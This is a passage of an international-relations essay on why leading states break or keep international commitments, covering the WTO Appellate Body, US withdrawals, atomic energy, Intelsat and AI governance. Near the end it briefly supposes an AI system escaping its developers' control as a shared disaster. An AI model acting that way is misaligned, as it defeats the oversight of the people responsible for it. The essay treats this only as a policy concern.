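The Appellate Body was the highest level of the World Trade Organization's dispute system, which Comerma (2026) describes as once "the most successful interstate adjudication system in international law". It heard appeals against the rulings of dispute panels. The United States had wanted binding rulings in the early 1990s, but then lost a series of cases, many of them over how it calculated duties on goods sold below their normal value. American officials under George W. Bush complained that the judges were inventing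 obligations. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for the body's American member.

In 2016 the Obama administration vetoed the reappointment of a South Korean judge to the WTO's Appellate Body, which it could do alone because appointments need consensus. Joost Pauwelyn, a trade lawyer, dates the blocking of the Appellate Body to that year and notes that both Trump and Biden continued it. Kawase explains that in the summer of 2017 the United States blocked the appointment of a successor to Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández, and did the same as other members' terms expired. By December 2019 the body had fewer than the three members it needed to hear a case, and the last member left in late 2020.

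However, a government that loses before a panel can still appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, so the ruling never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void", and governments had done it 32 times by April 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Appellate Body* article. These appeals restore the loser's veto that members gave up when they founded the WTO.

The United States has used this veto itself. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes a January 2026 panel ruling that tax credits for using American-made components under the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate law, broke three trade agreements. On February 24 the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time, and it also appealed the ruling to that body, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026). Naidu concludes that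 members demanding limits on other countries' subsidies have shown that they can run prohibited subsidies themselves without meaningful consequence.

But other states can do the same to the United States. In 2023 a panel ruled against the tariffs that China had imposed in retaliation for American duties on steel and aluminum, and China appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases. Indonesia did the same to the European Union in a dispute over raw materials. The EEAS's *EU STATEMENTS AT THE DISPUTE SETTLEMENT BODY MEETING, 24 February 2026* (2026) complained that Indonesia had repeatedly turned down offers of another way to appeal.

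On November 24, 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members, for the 102nd time, that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its appeals court. The United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). It argued that the judges had created new rights and obligations, and said it had already identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Some of these complaints may well be right. The United States could not easily correct a bad decision, because other governments would have had to agree to change the rules, but it could stop the court from working by refusing to agree to new judges.

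Talks on repairing the system have achieved little. Members agreed in 2022 to restore dispute settlement by 2024 but missed the deadline. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records that the United States circulated a paper in July 2023 that contained no proposals, and that a ministerial meeting in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on reform.

In 2020 the European Union, China and some of the other WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), in which three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear appeals between participants. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought it to 62 members with 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The European Union and its member states account for 28 of the 62. Japan, Britain and Brazil also belong, and they reaffirmed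 their support in March, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026).

The arrangement has had few cases. Its arbitrators decided their first appeal in 2022, over Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe, and a second in July 2025, over Chinese patent litigation. Participants may be settling disputes because they can no longer escape a ruling, but they may also be bringing fewer complaints. WTO members started 39 disputes in 2018. They started 10 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

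Panels still treat the Appellate Body's past decisions as authoritative, as IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* points out. This is close to what Keohane would expect, since states that benefit from the rules have maintained them without the leader. But the MPIA does not restrain the United States, which has not joined it.

### Withdrawals, arrears and tariffs since 2017

In his first term, Trump withdrew from the Paris Agreement on climate change and gave notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization (WHO). Biden rejoined the agreement and canceled the WHO withdrawal before it took effect. Trump gave notice of withdrawal from both again in January 2025, and the United States left both in January 2026. When it joined the WHO in 1948, the United States reserved the right to leave after a year's notice, provided it paid what it owed for the current year. It left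 with about $260 million unpaid, so this withdrawal was also a case of defunding.

On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies. This changed less than the number suggests, because by Good Authority's count only six are formal organizations with member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. These include the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the International Tropical Timber Organization. Some of the others, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so the United States had no membership to give up. Still, the United States had never before left more than two formal organizations in a year. The list also included the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty underlying the Paris Agreement.

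Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) point out in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* that Trump kept the United States in the UN, where it has a veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes. The organizations on his withdrawal list are mostly smaller bodies in which the United States has less influence.

Unpaid dues can do as much damage as a withdrawal. US law bars funding for UN agencies that admit Palestine as a member state, so the United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, in 2011. It lost its vote in 2013 and withdrew in 2018. When it returned in 2023, it promised to pay more than $600 million in arrears. It has since given notice that it will withdraw again on December 31, 2026. It also owed more than $2 billion to the UN's regular budget in early 2026.

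The tariffs of 2025 openly broke two basic trade rules. WTO members promise not to raise tariffs above agreed ceilings and, with some exceptions, to charge all members the same rate. After the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, the administration turned to other laws, including Section 301, which the United States had largely stopped using unilaterally after joining the WTO. By November most Brazilian goods faced an extra duty of 25 percent after one Section 301 investigation and another 12.5 percent after a second, on forced labor. Brazil asked for a WTO panel, and the United States used the one objection the rules allow. Brazil can ask again, but if it wins, the United States can appeal to the WTO's appeals court, which it has kept empty, so it now faces weaker consequences for breaking the tariff rules.

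### What predicts a withdrawal

Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals from international organizations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries. In an earlier study of the period since 1945, they counted about 200. They found no rising trend, even though there are now many more organizations to leave. States were more likely to withdraw if their preferences had moved away from those of other members or if their power was declining. Populist and nationalist governments were not systematically more likely to leave, and organizations with strong enforcement did not lose more members.

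Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute these patterns to bargaining. A dissatisfied member first tries to change an organization from inside and then threatens to leave. States carry out about 10 percent of such threats, and about half of the states that leave come back. In 2018, Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services pay each other. The other members agreed to terms that lowered American costs, especially on mail from China, and he withdrew the notice.

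On this view, a declining state should make its threat early because its bargaining position will get worse, while a rising state can wait. Ikenberry also starts from expected decline, but he thinks it makes a leader value common rules more. Both could be true of the same state if it valued rules in general but wanted to renegotiate the ones it disliked while it still could. The statistics are only indirect evidence about leaders, however, because most of the 198 countries they cover were never leaders.

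In 1971 the United States broke its promise to convert dollars into gold because it was running out of gold, but it could still demand new exchange rates because other countries needed its market. The WTO case looks more like a difference in preferences, since 132 members want to fill the Appellate Body vacancies and the United States does not. Its economic size matters too, because a small country that blocked appointments for nine years would probably have faced much more pressure to stop.

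### What leaving has cost

States that leave organizations tend to look less reliable to investors and other governments, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. In the American cases, the effects of this lost trust are hard to detect or to separate from those of other causes. The dollar lost value after 1971 and inflation rose, but loose monetary policy and the oil shock of 1973 contributed to both. Governments kept holding dollars because they had no good alternative, so the breach hurt the United States less than it would have hurt almost any other country.

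The harm to the United States from blocking the Appellate Body is easier to identify, though not large so far. American exporters cannot rely on a WTO ruling against a government that is willing to appeal it, because no one can hear the appeal. Other members are also developing appeal procedures and case law without the United States. The United States returned to UNESCO in 2023 partly because China had gained influence there while it was away.

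A leader's departure might also destroy an organization. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that one in six withdrawals is followed by the organization's death. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), however, they doubt that withdrawal and death are generally linked. They find that losing a founding member makes collapse more likely, while losing an economically powerful one can help an organization survive, because the remaining members may unite and reform it. The United States is usually both a founder and an economic power, so it is unclear from their findings whether the regimes it designed would survive its departure.

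WHO members adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, four months after Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the organization. One suggestion is that the American exit may have made it easier for the rest to agree. But they had been negotiating since 2022, and the United States had taken part for most of that time, so its absence can explain at most the final stage.

### Departures and decline

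Schweller's test tracks departures from the rules as the leader declines, so its result depends on how one measures decline. At market exchange rates, the United States produced about 40 percent of world output in 1960 and about a quarter in both 1980 and 2024. But China's share rose from less than 2 percent in 1990 to about 17 percent in 2024.

If decline means a smaller share of world output, most of the American decline happened before 1980. By that measure, the 1971 breach fits Schweller's expectation, but the many departures since 2017 do not, because the American share had hardly changed. If decline means a smaller lead over the nearest rival, the recent departures fit well, but the United States also left the missile treaty and invaded Iraq when its lead was near its peak. Departures have become more common since 2017, but over the whole period they do not follow American power closely.

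The idea that habits and domestic constituencies strengthen compliance over time fits these cases poorly. Officials, exporters and lawyers had worked with the Appellate Body for more than twenty years but could not save it. Changes in American politics explain much better why the United States repeatedly left and rejoined UNESCO and the Paris Agreement, but they do not explain its blocking of Appellate Body judges, which continued under presidents of both parties.

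Most of the record seems to fit the idea that states leave when they have little to lose by it. The United States broke its promise to exchange dollars for gold when it could not have kept it much longer, blocked the appointment of judges where one country's refusal was enough, and stayed in bodies that gave it a veto or extra votes. But this explanation is rather too flexible, since one can usually argue after a state has left that it had little to lose. It would be more convincing if someone had measured the potential losses beforehand.

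The WTO also fits Gilpin's account poorly. He expected rising challengers to overturn the old rules, but the United States, the leading power, disabled the WTO's Appellate Body, and China joined the substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). China does not defend binding rulings in every case, since it blocked one in a dispute with the United States by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. But it has accepted them in disputes with other MPIA members, which is more than the United States has done.

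### Ikenberry's response

In *Reflections on After Victory*, Ikenberry called the first Trump administration's policy a "radical assault" on the postwar order. He had already argued in *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive* (2018) that the order would outlast such an attack because more people, in Western and non-Western countries, have a stake in it than oppose it. He urged readers to separate American dominance from the international order, which also includes older rules on sovereignty and many agreements that reflect other states' interests. He argued that rising states face a "buffet of options and choices", and that most want to gain authority within existing institutions rather than to destroy them.

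The MPIA and the IMF's survival after 1971 both support this argument, but one of Ikenberry's own examples is weaker now. He cited the WTO as giving rising states a way to challenge discrimination and protect their access to markets. The United States was already blocking appointments to its Appellate Body when he wrote that, and the following year the body could no longer hear new appeals.

His reply also changes who benefits from binding. In *After Victory*, early rules protect the declining leader. If the order survives because other states want it, they may keep the benefits while the leader's later governments give up its share. A leader deciding whether to bind itself would then have to consider both whether the rules will last and whether its own successors will want the protection.

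## Earlier bargains over a technology one state led: atomic energy and satellites

The trade and monetary rules that the United States later broke came from a period when it led in almost everything. A lead in a single new technology can disappear much faster. The United States had such a lead in atomic energy in the 1940s and in communications satellites in the 1960s, and both times it offered to share the technology with other states on certain conditions. On atomic energy, it made secret promises to Britain, which it abandoned within three years, and proposed international ownership, which the Soviet Union refused. On satellites, it founded an international organization, Intelsat, which outlasted American control.

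### Britain's secret partnership

British scientists concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible, when American work was less advanced. By 1943 the United States had the money and the factories, and it had stopped sharing most of what it learned with Britain. At Quebec that August, Churchill got Roosevelt to resume the exchange. He offered Britain's scientists and research, and gave up any claim to postwar commercial benefits beyond what the president considered fair.

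In return, Britain gained a formal veto over American use of the bomb. In the text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the two governments promised never to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. They would exchange research fully, but share information about large plants only where this would help finish the bomb quickly. That limit mattered more after the war, when Britain wanted to build its own plants. In July 1945 British officials consented to the bombing of Japan, so nobody found out whether a refusal would have stopped President Truman.

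In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill initialed a memorandum under which "full collaboration" on atomic energy would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. They also turned down the earliest chance to accept common rules, rejecting a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb and seek an agreement on its control. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged an approach to the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, since an offer made afterward might look like a threat.

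Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials found they had no authenticated copy of the memorandum. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the British copy in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

In November 1945 Truman signed a new statement in favor of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill, thought it entitled Britain to help with the plutonium reactors it planned to build, but Truman answered that it covered only basic science. Arneson's State Department memo, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes two other American objections. Britain seemed a dangerously exposed place for reactors in a future war. The United Nations Charter also required governments to register new agreements, and publicity for this one might have upset the coming talks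 on international control.

Congress settled the dispute in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The act prohibited nearly all exchange of atomic information with other governments and made no exception for Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the wartime promises they would have had to honor, and McMahon reportedly told Churchill later that he would not have cut Britain off if he had known. But when leading senators learned of the Quebec Agreement in 1947, they were appalled that American use of the bomb required Britain's consent. Earlier disclosure might therefore have ended that requirement even sooner.

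The United States lost very little by breaking the promises, because Britain needed an American loan in 1946 and Marshall aid soon afterward. Britain's main advantage was uranium. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain accumulated far more than it could use while the American program ran short. In January 1948 Britain agreed to replace the Quebec Agreement. The change ended Britain's consent right, and the United States began to receive most of the available ore. In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson acknowledges that Washington then shared less than the British wanted. By then Britain had run down its stockpile and had much less ore to withhold.

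Britain and the United States resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958. Britain had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, so it had designs worth seeing, and the United States had less reason to keep secrets from it. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made the United States more eager for allied help. Congress amended the McMahon Act, and in July 1958 the two governments signed a defense agreement that is still in force. This time the promise was published and backed by a change in the law. Britain never regained a general veto over American use of the bomb.

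### The Baruch Plan

In the summer of 1946, the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other state had any. On June 14, Truman's negotiator, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority take over atomic energy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the authority would own all uranium mines and the plants that process and enrich the uranium. Governments could carry on only harmless atomic activities, and only with a license from the authority.

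International ownership would make violations easier to detect. Peaceful and military programs use much the same enrichment plants, so an inspector who visits a national plant has to work out what it is for. Under Baruch's plan, a government would be in violation simply by possessing such a plant.

Most of the plan came from a report that a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had finished in March, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific influence. The group had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. As the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains, Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. This would have removed the American veto too, but in 1946 the United States could count on a majority and had little need for a veto.

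Baruch proposed that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the authority full information on how to make them only after a system of control and punishment was working. Evatt quoted this sequence in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable to his colleagues in the Australian government.

If the plan had collapsed after the authority had surveyed the world's uranium and taken over the mines, the Soviet Union would have revealed its deposits and stopped its own program, while the United States would still have had its bombs. Even after the last stage, American engineers would have known how to build more. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, therefore carried most of the risk that the agreement would fail.

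Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that governments do the reverse, first banning atomic weapons and then discussing how to ensure compliance. According to a US government paper in the archive of ICAAD, governments would have had to destroy their stocks within three months of ratification, and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. This sequence would have left the United States exposed instead, since it would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

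The Soviet government also objected to who would run the authority. It complained that the authority would be a trust dominated by the United States, which could always count on a majority, according to a New Zealand account in that country's National Library. This was a reasonable description of the United Nations at the time, and in 1948 Kennan was still worried about losing that majority.

The Soviet position moved a little. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned that the position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would work within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

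Baruch pressed for a quick vote, but Time's *Atomic Age* reported that only Australia and Brazil still supported his demand, and that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked American inflexibility. The commission still approved its report on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the *New York Herald Tribune* story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

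Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash program in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. American officials never considered concessions on the main proposal. The episode is weak evidence on whether a leading state would keep a promise to give up such a weapon, because the United States never came close to having to do so.

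### How long the monopoly would last

American experts disagreed about how long the American lead would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, warned that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. All three served on Acheson's committee, so the people designing the American offer disagreed about how soon it would lose value.

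The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test, so Bush and Conant had been nearly right. The Central Intelligence Agency had forecast mid-1953 as the most likely date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. It repeated this forecast on September 20, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. The agency had underestimated Soviet access to ore in Eastern Europe and the help from spies, whose information let Soviet engineers copy the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

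A leader that expects its monopoly to last twenty years has much less reason to make concessions than one that expects it to last four. As in the two-period calculation, disagreement about how long the monopoly will last can prevent a deal. The Soviet government knew how hard it was working on a bomb, while most American officials did not, so the United States probably demanded more than its remaining lead justified. But Stalin would still have wanted a bomb if the American forecast had been more accurate.

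### How Intelsat began

In early 1964 the United States was the only country that had launched communications satellites. American officials expected Europe to need many years to build a competing system, but they did not expect the American lead to last. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for a meeting with European governments that February, said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years". It also predicted that the Europeans would accept American management at first in exchange for assurances about the later organization.

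Officials expected their advantage to shrink and planned the negotiation with that in mind. This is much clearer evidence of Ikenberry's premise than anything in Kennan's 1948 paper.

The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it had several reasons to include others. Kennedy wanted a quick success in space and a network that would reach poor countries before the Soviet Union did. The obvious alternative, a system owned by the telephone company AT&T, would have used satellites in lower orbits and mainly served the busy routes between rich countries. The United States also needed foreign cooperation, because a satellite link to France was useless unless France allowed a ground station.

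The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), which opened for signature in August 1964, lists nineteen countries as original members. They would own the satellites jointly, with ownership shares and votes proportional to what each paid. The American member was COMSAT, a private company that Congress had authorized in 1962. It held 61 percent of the votes and managed the system. Britain had the next largest share, with 8.4 percent.

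With 61 percent, COMSAT could decide ordinary matters alone. On fourteen important ones, such as the type of satellite and the budget, it needed 12.5 more votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so COMSAT also needed at least 4 from Europe. If members could not agree within sixty days, some of these decisions required only 8.5 additional votes, so European governments could delay them but not block them on their own. The agreement also limited newcomers to 17 percent of the total, which kept the American share from falling below about 50.6 percent.

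The members shared the project's inventions without charge, but the agreement excluded those relating to rockets. The United States kept its rocket technology to itself, and from 1965 it used its control of launches to discourage rival satellite systems.

### The renegotiation

The Europeans accepted these terms because the agreement was temporary. Article IX required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference within three months of the report. The parties hoped to have the new arrangements in force by January 1970. But the old terms would continue until new ones replaced them, so the United States had little reason to hurry. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years later than the parties had hoped.

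In 1967, American officials tried to keep much of their control over Intelsat. They proposed that COMSAT continue as manager and that the assembly of members have only a minor role, according to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*. But by the time of the conference, Intelsat had about 69 members, as an American participant recalled in an interview for COMSAT History, and many of them wanted a more international organization. France and others were also interested in regional satellite systems. In a memo in the National Archives, an official considered such systems a fundamental danger to Intelsat's whole structure.

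| | Interim terms (1964) | Permanent terms (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the American vote | 61 percent at first, never below about 50.6 | At most 40 percent |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5 more | Two thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all but three governors |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition to 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a review |

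The permanent terms took away the American veto. Under Article IX of the agreement in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), a governor with 40 percent of the vote could prevent the others from reaching two thirds, but a proposal could still pass if all but three governors agreed. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors to join it in blocking a proposal.

Intelsat did most of what its founders wanted. It launched its first satellite in April 1965, covered the world by 1969 and faced almost no competition in international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union had objected in June 1964 that voting by telephone traffic would give the United States control, and the American delegates answered that the country that had pioneered the technology should have the main influence at first. The Soviet Union later founded a rival, Intersputnik, which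 stayed small. The Soviet refusal to take part did far less damage than in 1946 because a telephone network, unlike a ban on atomic weapons, can work without a rival state. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after regional satellites and fiber-optic cables had taken much of its business.

The timing of concessions in Intelsat was the reverse of that in *After Victory*, where the leader makes them early. The United States took control first and promised to give some of it up later, when it expected to be weaker anyway. The terms changed as power shifted, as Gilpin would expect, but on a rough schedule and without a rival overturning the organization.

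### What helped the terms last

The Hyde Park memorandum set no end date for cooperation, which in practice lasted less than two years. Intelsat survived for decades, although its first terms were temporary. A date for renegotiation let the Europeans accept terms they disliked and gave them a reason to stay and argue for better ones. Automatic expiry of the interim terms would have protected them more.

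Joint ownership gave every member something to lose. A government could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, but it still had to pay its share of contracts already made. By leaving, the United States would have lost access to a network in which its partners owned the ground stations and handled the other end of each call. The Baruch Plan also proposed international ownership, but that could not make the Soviet Union want to join.

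Partners also kept their influence longer if the leader needed them continuously. Britain's surplus uranium gave it influence only until the United States obtained the uranium. The United States needed other Intelsat members' ground stations to work every day, so those members kept their influence as the system grew.

Satellites may have been easier to bargain over because losing control of a telephone network is much less dangerous than losing control of atomic bombs. Three bargains are too few to separate the effect of the stakes from the effects of the terms. However, the British-American agreement of 1958 concerned nuclear weapons and has lasted longer than Intelsat did as an intergovernmental organization. High stakes evidently do not rule out a lasting bargain between close allies when both have something to contribute.

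### Intelsat as a model for AI

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that governments could develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) through an organization like Intelsat. They define AGI as AI that can match the best people at nearly all economically valuable mental work. Comparisons with the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN are more common, but they expect AGI to be mainly a commercial technology, as satellites were.

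MacAskill and Hadshar think the United States would gain allied talent, money and legitimacy, while its allies would gain access to the technology and some say in its use. Weighted voting would keep the United States in the lead, and interim terms among a few allies would let the project start quickly. Intelsat took only two years to set up after Congress authorized COMSAT. They do not claim that an international project is the right policy, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the alternatives. MacAskill later made a more detailed proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*.

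The military uses of AI are a serious difficulty. In 1964 the Pentagon considered sharing COMSAT's satellites. Sweden and Austria said they could not join a system with half its capacity reserved for the American military, according to documents published by the US State Department. Armed forces built separate satellites instead. Governments would find it harder to separate civilian from military AI, because the same general model could help a company write software and an army break into a network. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full access to a small group of trusted allies. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that even then an international project might struggle to keep the technology from spreading.

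The expected shift in power may also be different for AI. The United States could promise to give up influence over Intelsat because it expected to lose some anyway. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance in AI grew over time. Its allies would also have less reason to believe a promise to renegotiate, since keeping it would require the United States to give up the most influence when it least needed to.

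The allies have more to offer now than in 1964. Advanced AI depends on chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, with machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and the United States cannot currently replace either company. But it could build up its own chip industry, or buy enough chips to develop AGI before a dispute began. Its allies would then be in much the same position as Britain after 1948, when most of the uranium was going to the United States.

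## Whether a prospective AI leader has the motive to bind itself

American officials expected their lead in satellites to shrink, so they offered their partners better terms that would take effect later. In the two-period calculation, a leader has a reason to accept rules early if its lead will shrink, and to wait if its lead will grow. In late 2026, there was evidence for both outcomes for the American lead in AI.

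### How long the lead might last

Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. Neither figure covers models that companies have built but not released, so the real gap may be larger.

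A seven-month lead can last for decades if both countries improve at the same speed. One reason to expect it to shrink is that copying is easier than inventing. In April the White House accused foreign groups, mainly Chinese, of taking American companies' work on an industrial scale, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). *Distilling* means training a model on another model's answers, and American companies suspected that Chinese users had set up thousands of fake accounts to collect them. Distilling would help China keep up, but it is not an obvious way to overtake the United States.

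Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence expect the United States and China to approach parity and think China could lead in large language models by 2030, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026). They also expect the United States to keep its advantage in the most powerful base models, so their forecast of American decline is mixed.

The best evidence that the lead might grow comes from the nonprofit evaluator METR, which spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.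 But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

Suppose the leader starts seven months ahead, its rival keeps to the old pace, and we measure the gap in months of progress at that pace. If the leader doubles its pace, the gap after a year is 19 months. At 1.1 times the old pace it is about 8 months, and at 2.9 times it is about 30. If both sides double their pace, the gap in capability stays the same, but the rival can cover it in three and a half months instead of seven. METR's results do not establish which case is closest to the truth, because METR studied one American company and Chinese laboratories can also use AI in their research.

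Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. A government that expected this would see little point in insuring itself against decline over the next twenty years.

Other governments cannot easily check such a forecast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

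### What officials seem to expect

Uncertainty about who will lead can also make rules attractive, but a state confident of winning lacks this motive, and American officials sound confident. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said at the Hudson Institute that "we will win the AI race" and that American-led systems had to become the global default. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has suggested that Chinese breakthroughs have American origins.

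Officials would probably say such things in public whatever they thought in private. The State Department's efforts to deny China minerals, chips and partners suggest that officials are less sure of winning than they sound.

### What the United States needs from others

The United States relies on other countries to make AI and to buy it. Helberg has pointed out that the know-how to design a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it can all be in different countries. More than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms live abroad, according to *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). The four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and they will need a lot of customers to earn that back.

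Washington has sometimes backed away from fully using this position. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule on chip exports, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026). The rule would have required even close allies to invest more in American data centers to buy large quantities of AI chips. The department gave no reason, so we cannot tell whether allied objections played a part.

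The government also imposed and later lifted export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes growing urgency in Europe to depend less on American technology. It predicts that any US administration will use access as a "carrot and stick" while the capability gap lasts. European governments that expect this have a reason to pay for alternatives, even somewhat worse ones. This is a disadvantage of staying free to restrict access.

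However, the need for partners gives the United States a motive to bind itself only on access to chips and models. A Dutch or Japanese supplier wants to know that Washington will not cut its country off, but it may not care how powerful the models in American laboratories become. The United States could therefore satisfy its partners completely without accepting any limit on what it builds.

### Fear of a shared disaster

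A leader might accept limits on what it builds if it feared the technology itself. An AI system that escaped its developers' control, or helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, could harm the United States no matter which country built it. The United States would then have a reason to limit its own work if its rivals accepted the same limits. Ikenberry's theory does not include this motive. Because this fear does not depend on expected decline, it could also give a leader that expects to grow a reason to accept limits.

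The strength of the motive depends on how bad the leader thinks a disaster would be. In this invented example, each outcome is worth the leader's gain minus the chance of a disaster times its severity.

| | Leader's gain if there is no disaster | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both states accept limits | 2.5 | 5% |
| Only the leader races | 4 | 15% |
| Both race | 3 | 20% |
| Only the rival races | 1 | 15% |

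If the leader's loss from a disaster would be less than about 3.3, it prefers a race to limits on both sides. If the loss would be between 3.3 and 15, it wants an agreement but would gain by secretly breaking it. For example, when the loss is 10, the leader's payoff is 2 if both states comply and 2.5 if only the rival does. Between 15 and 40, the leader will keep to the limits as long as its rival does. Above 40, it will hold back even if the rival races.

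Finke compares AI with nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have ended in nuclear war at one in three or more, and Finke thinks beliefs like this led states to accept international inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But that treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, so it mostly bound the followers. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is a better example of a leader binding itself. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and it gave up these tests on condition that the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Fallout was part of the reason, since it harmed people no matter which country ran the test. The United States could still test underground, though, so it did not give up much.

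Fear of a disaster gives a leader more reason to seek an agreement when its lead is small, whereas Ikenberry expects more binding when the gap is large. If the United States were ten years ahead, it could slow down by itself and still reach any dangerous capability first. With a lead of seven months, it can delay that danger only briefly unless China slows down too.

China would have to share the fear. A state that is behind might reasonably suspect that a common limit was meant to keep it behind.

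### Promises of supply

A government can sponsor rules that bind everyone except itself, so it helps to ask what each initiative would stop its sponsor from doing. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, calls on the United States, in language close to Ikenberry's, to turn its advantage in data centers, chips and models into "an enduring global alliance". It proposes to do this through exports of American AI, tighter export controls and efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, none of which restricts the United States.

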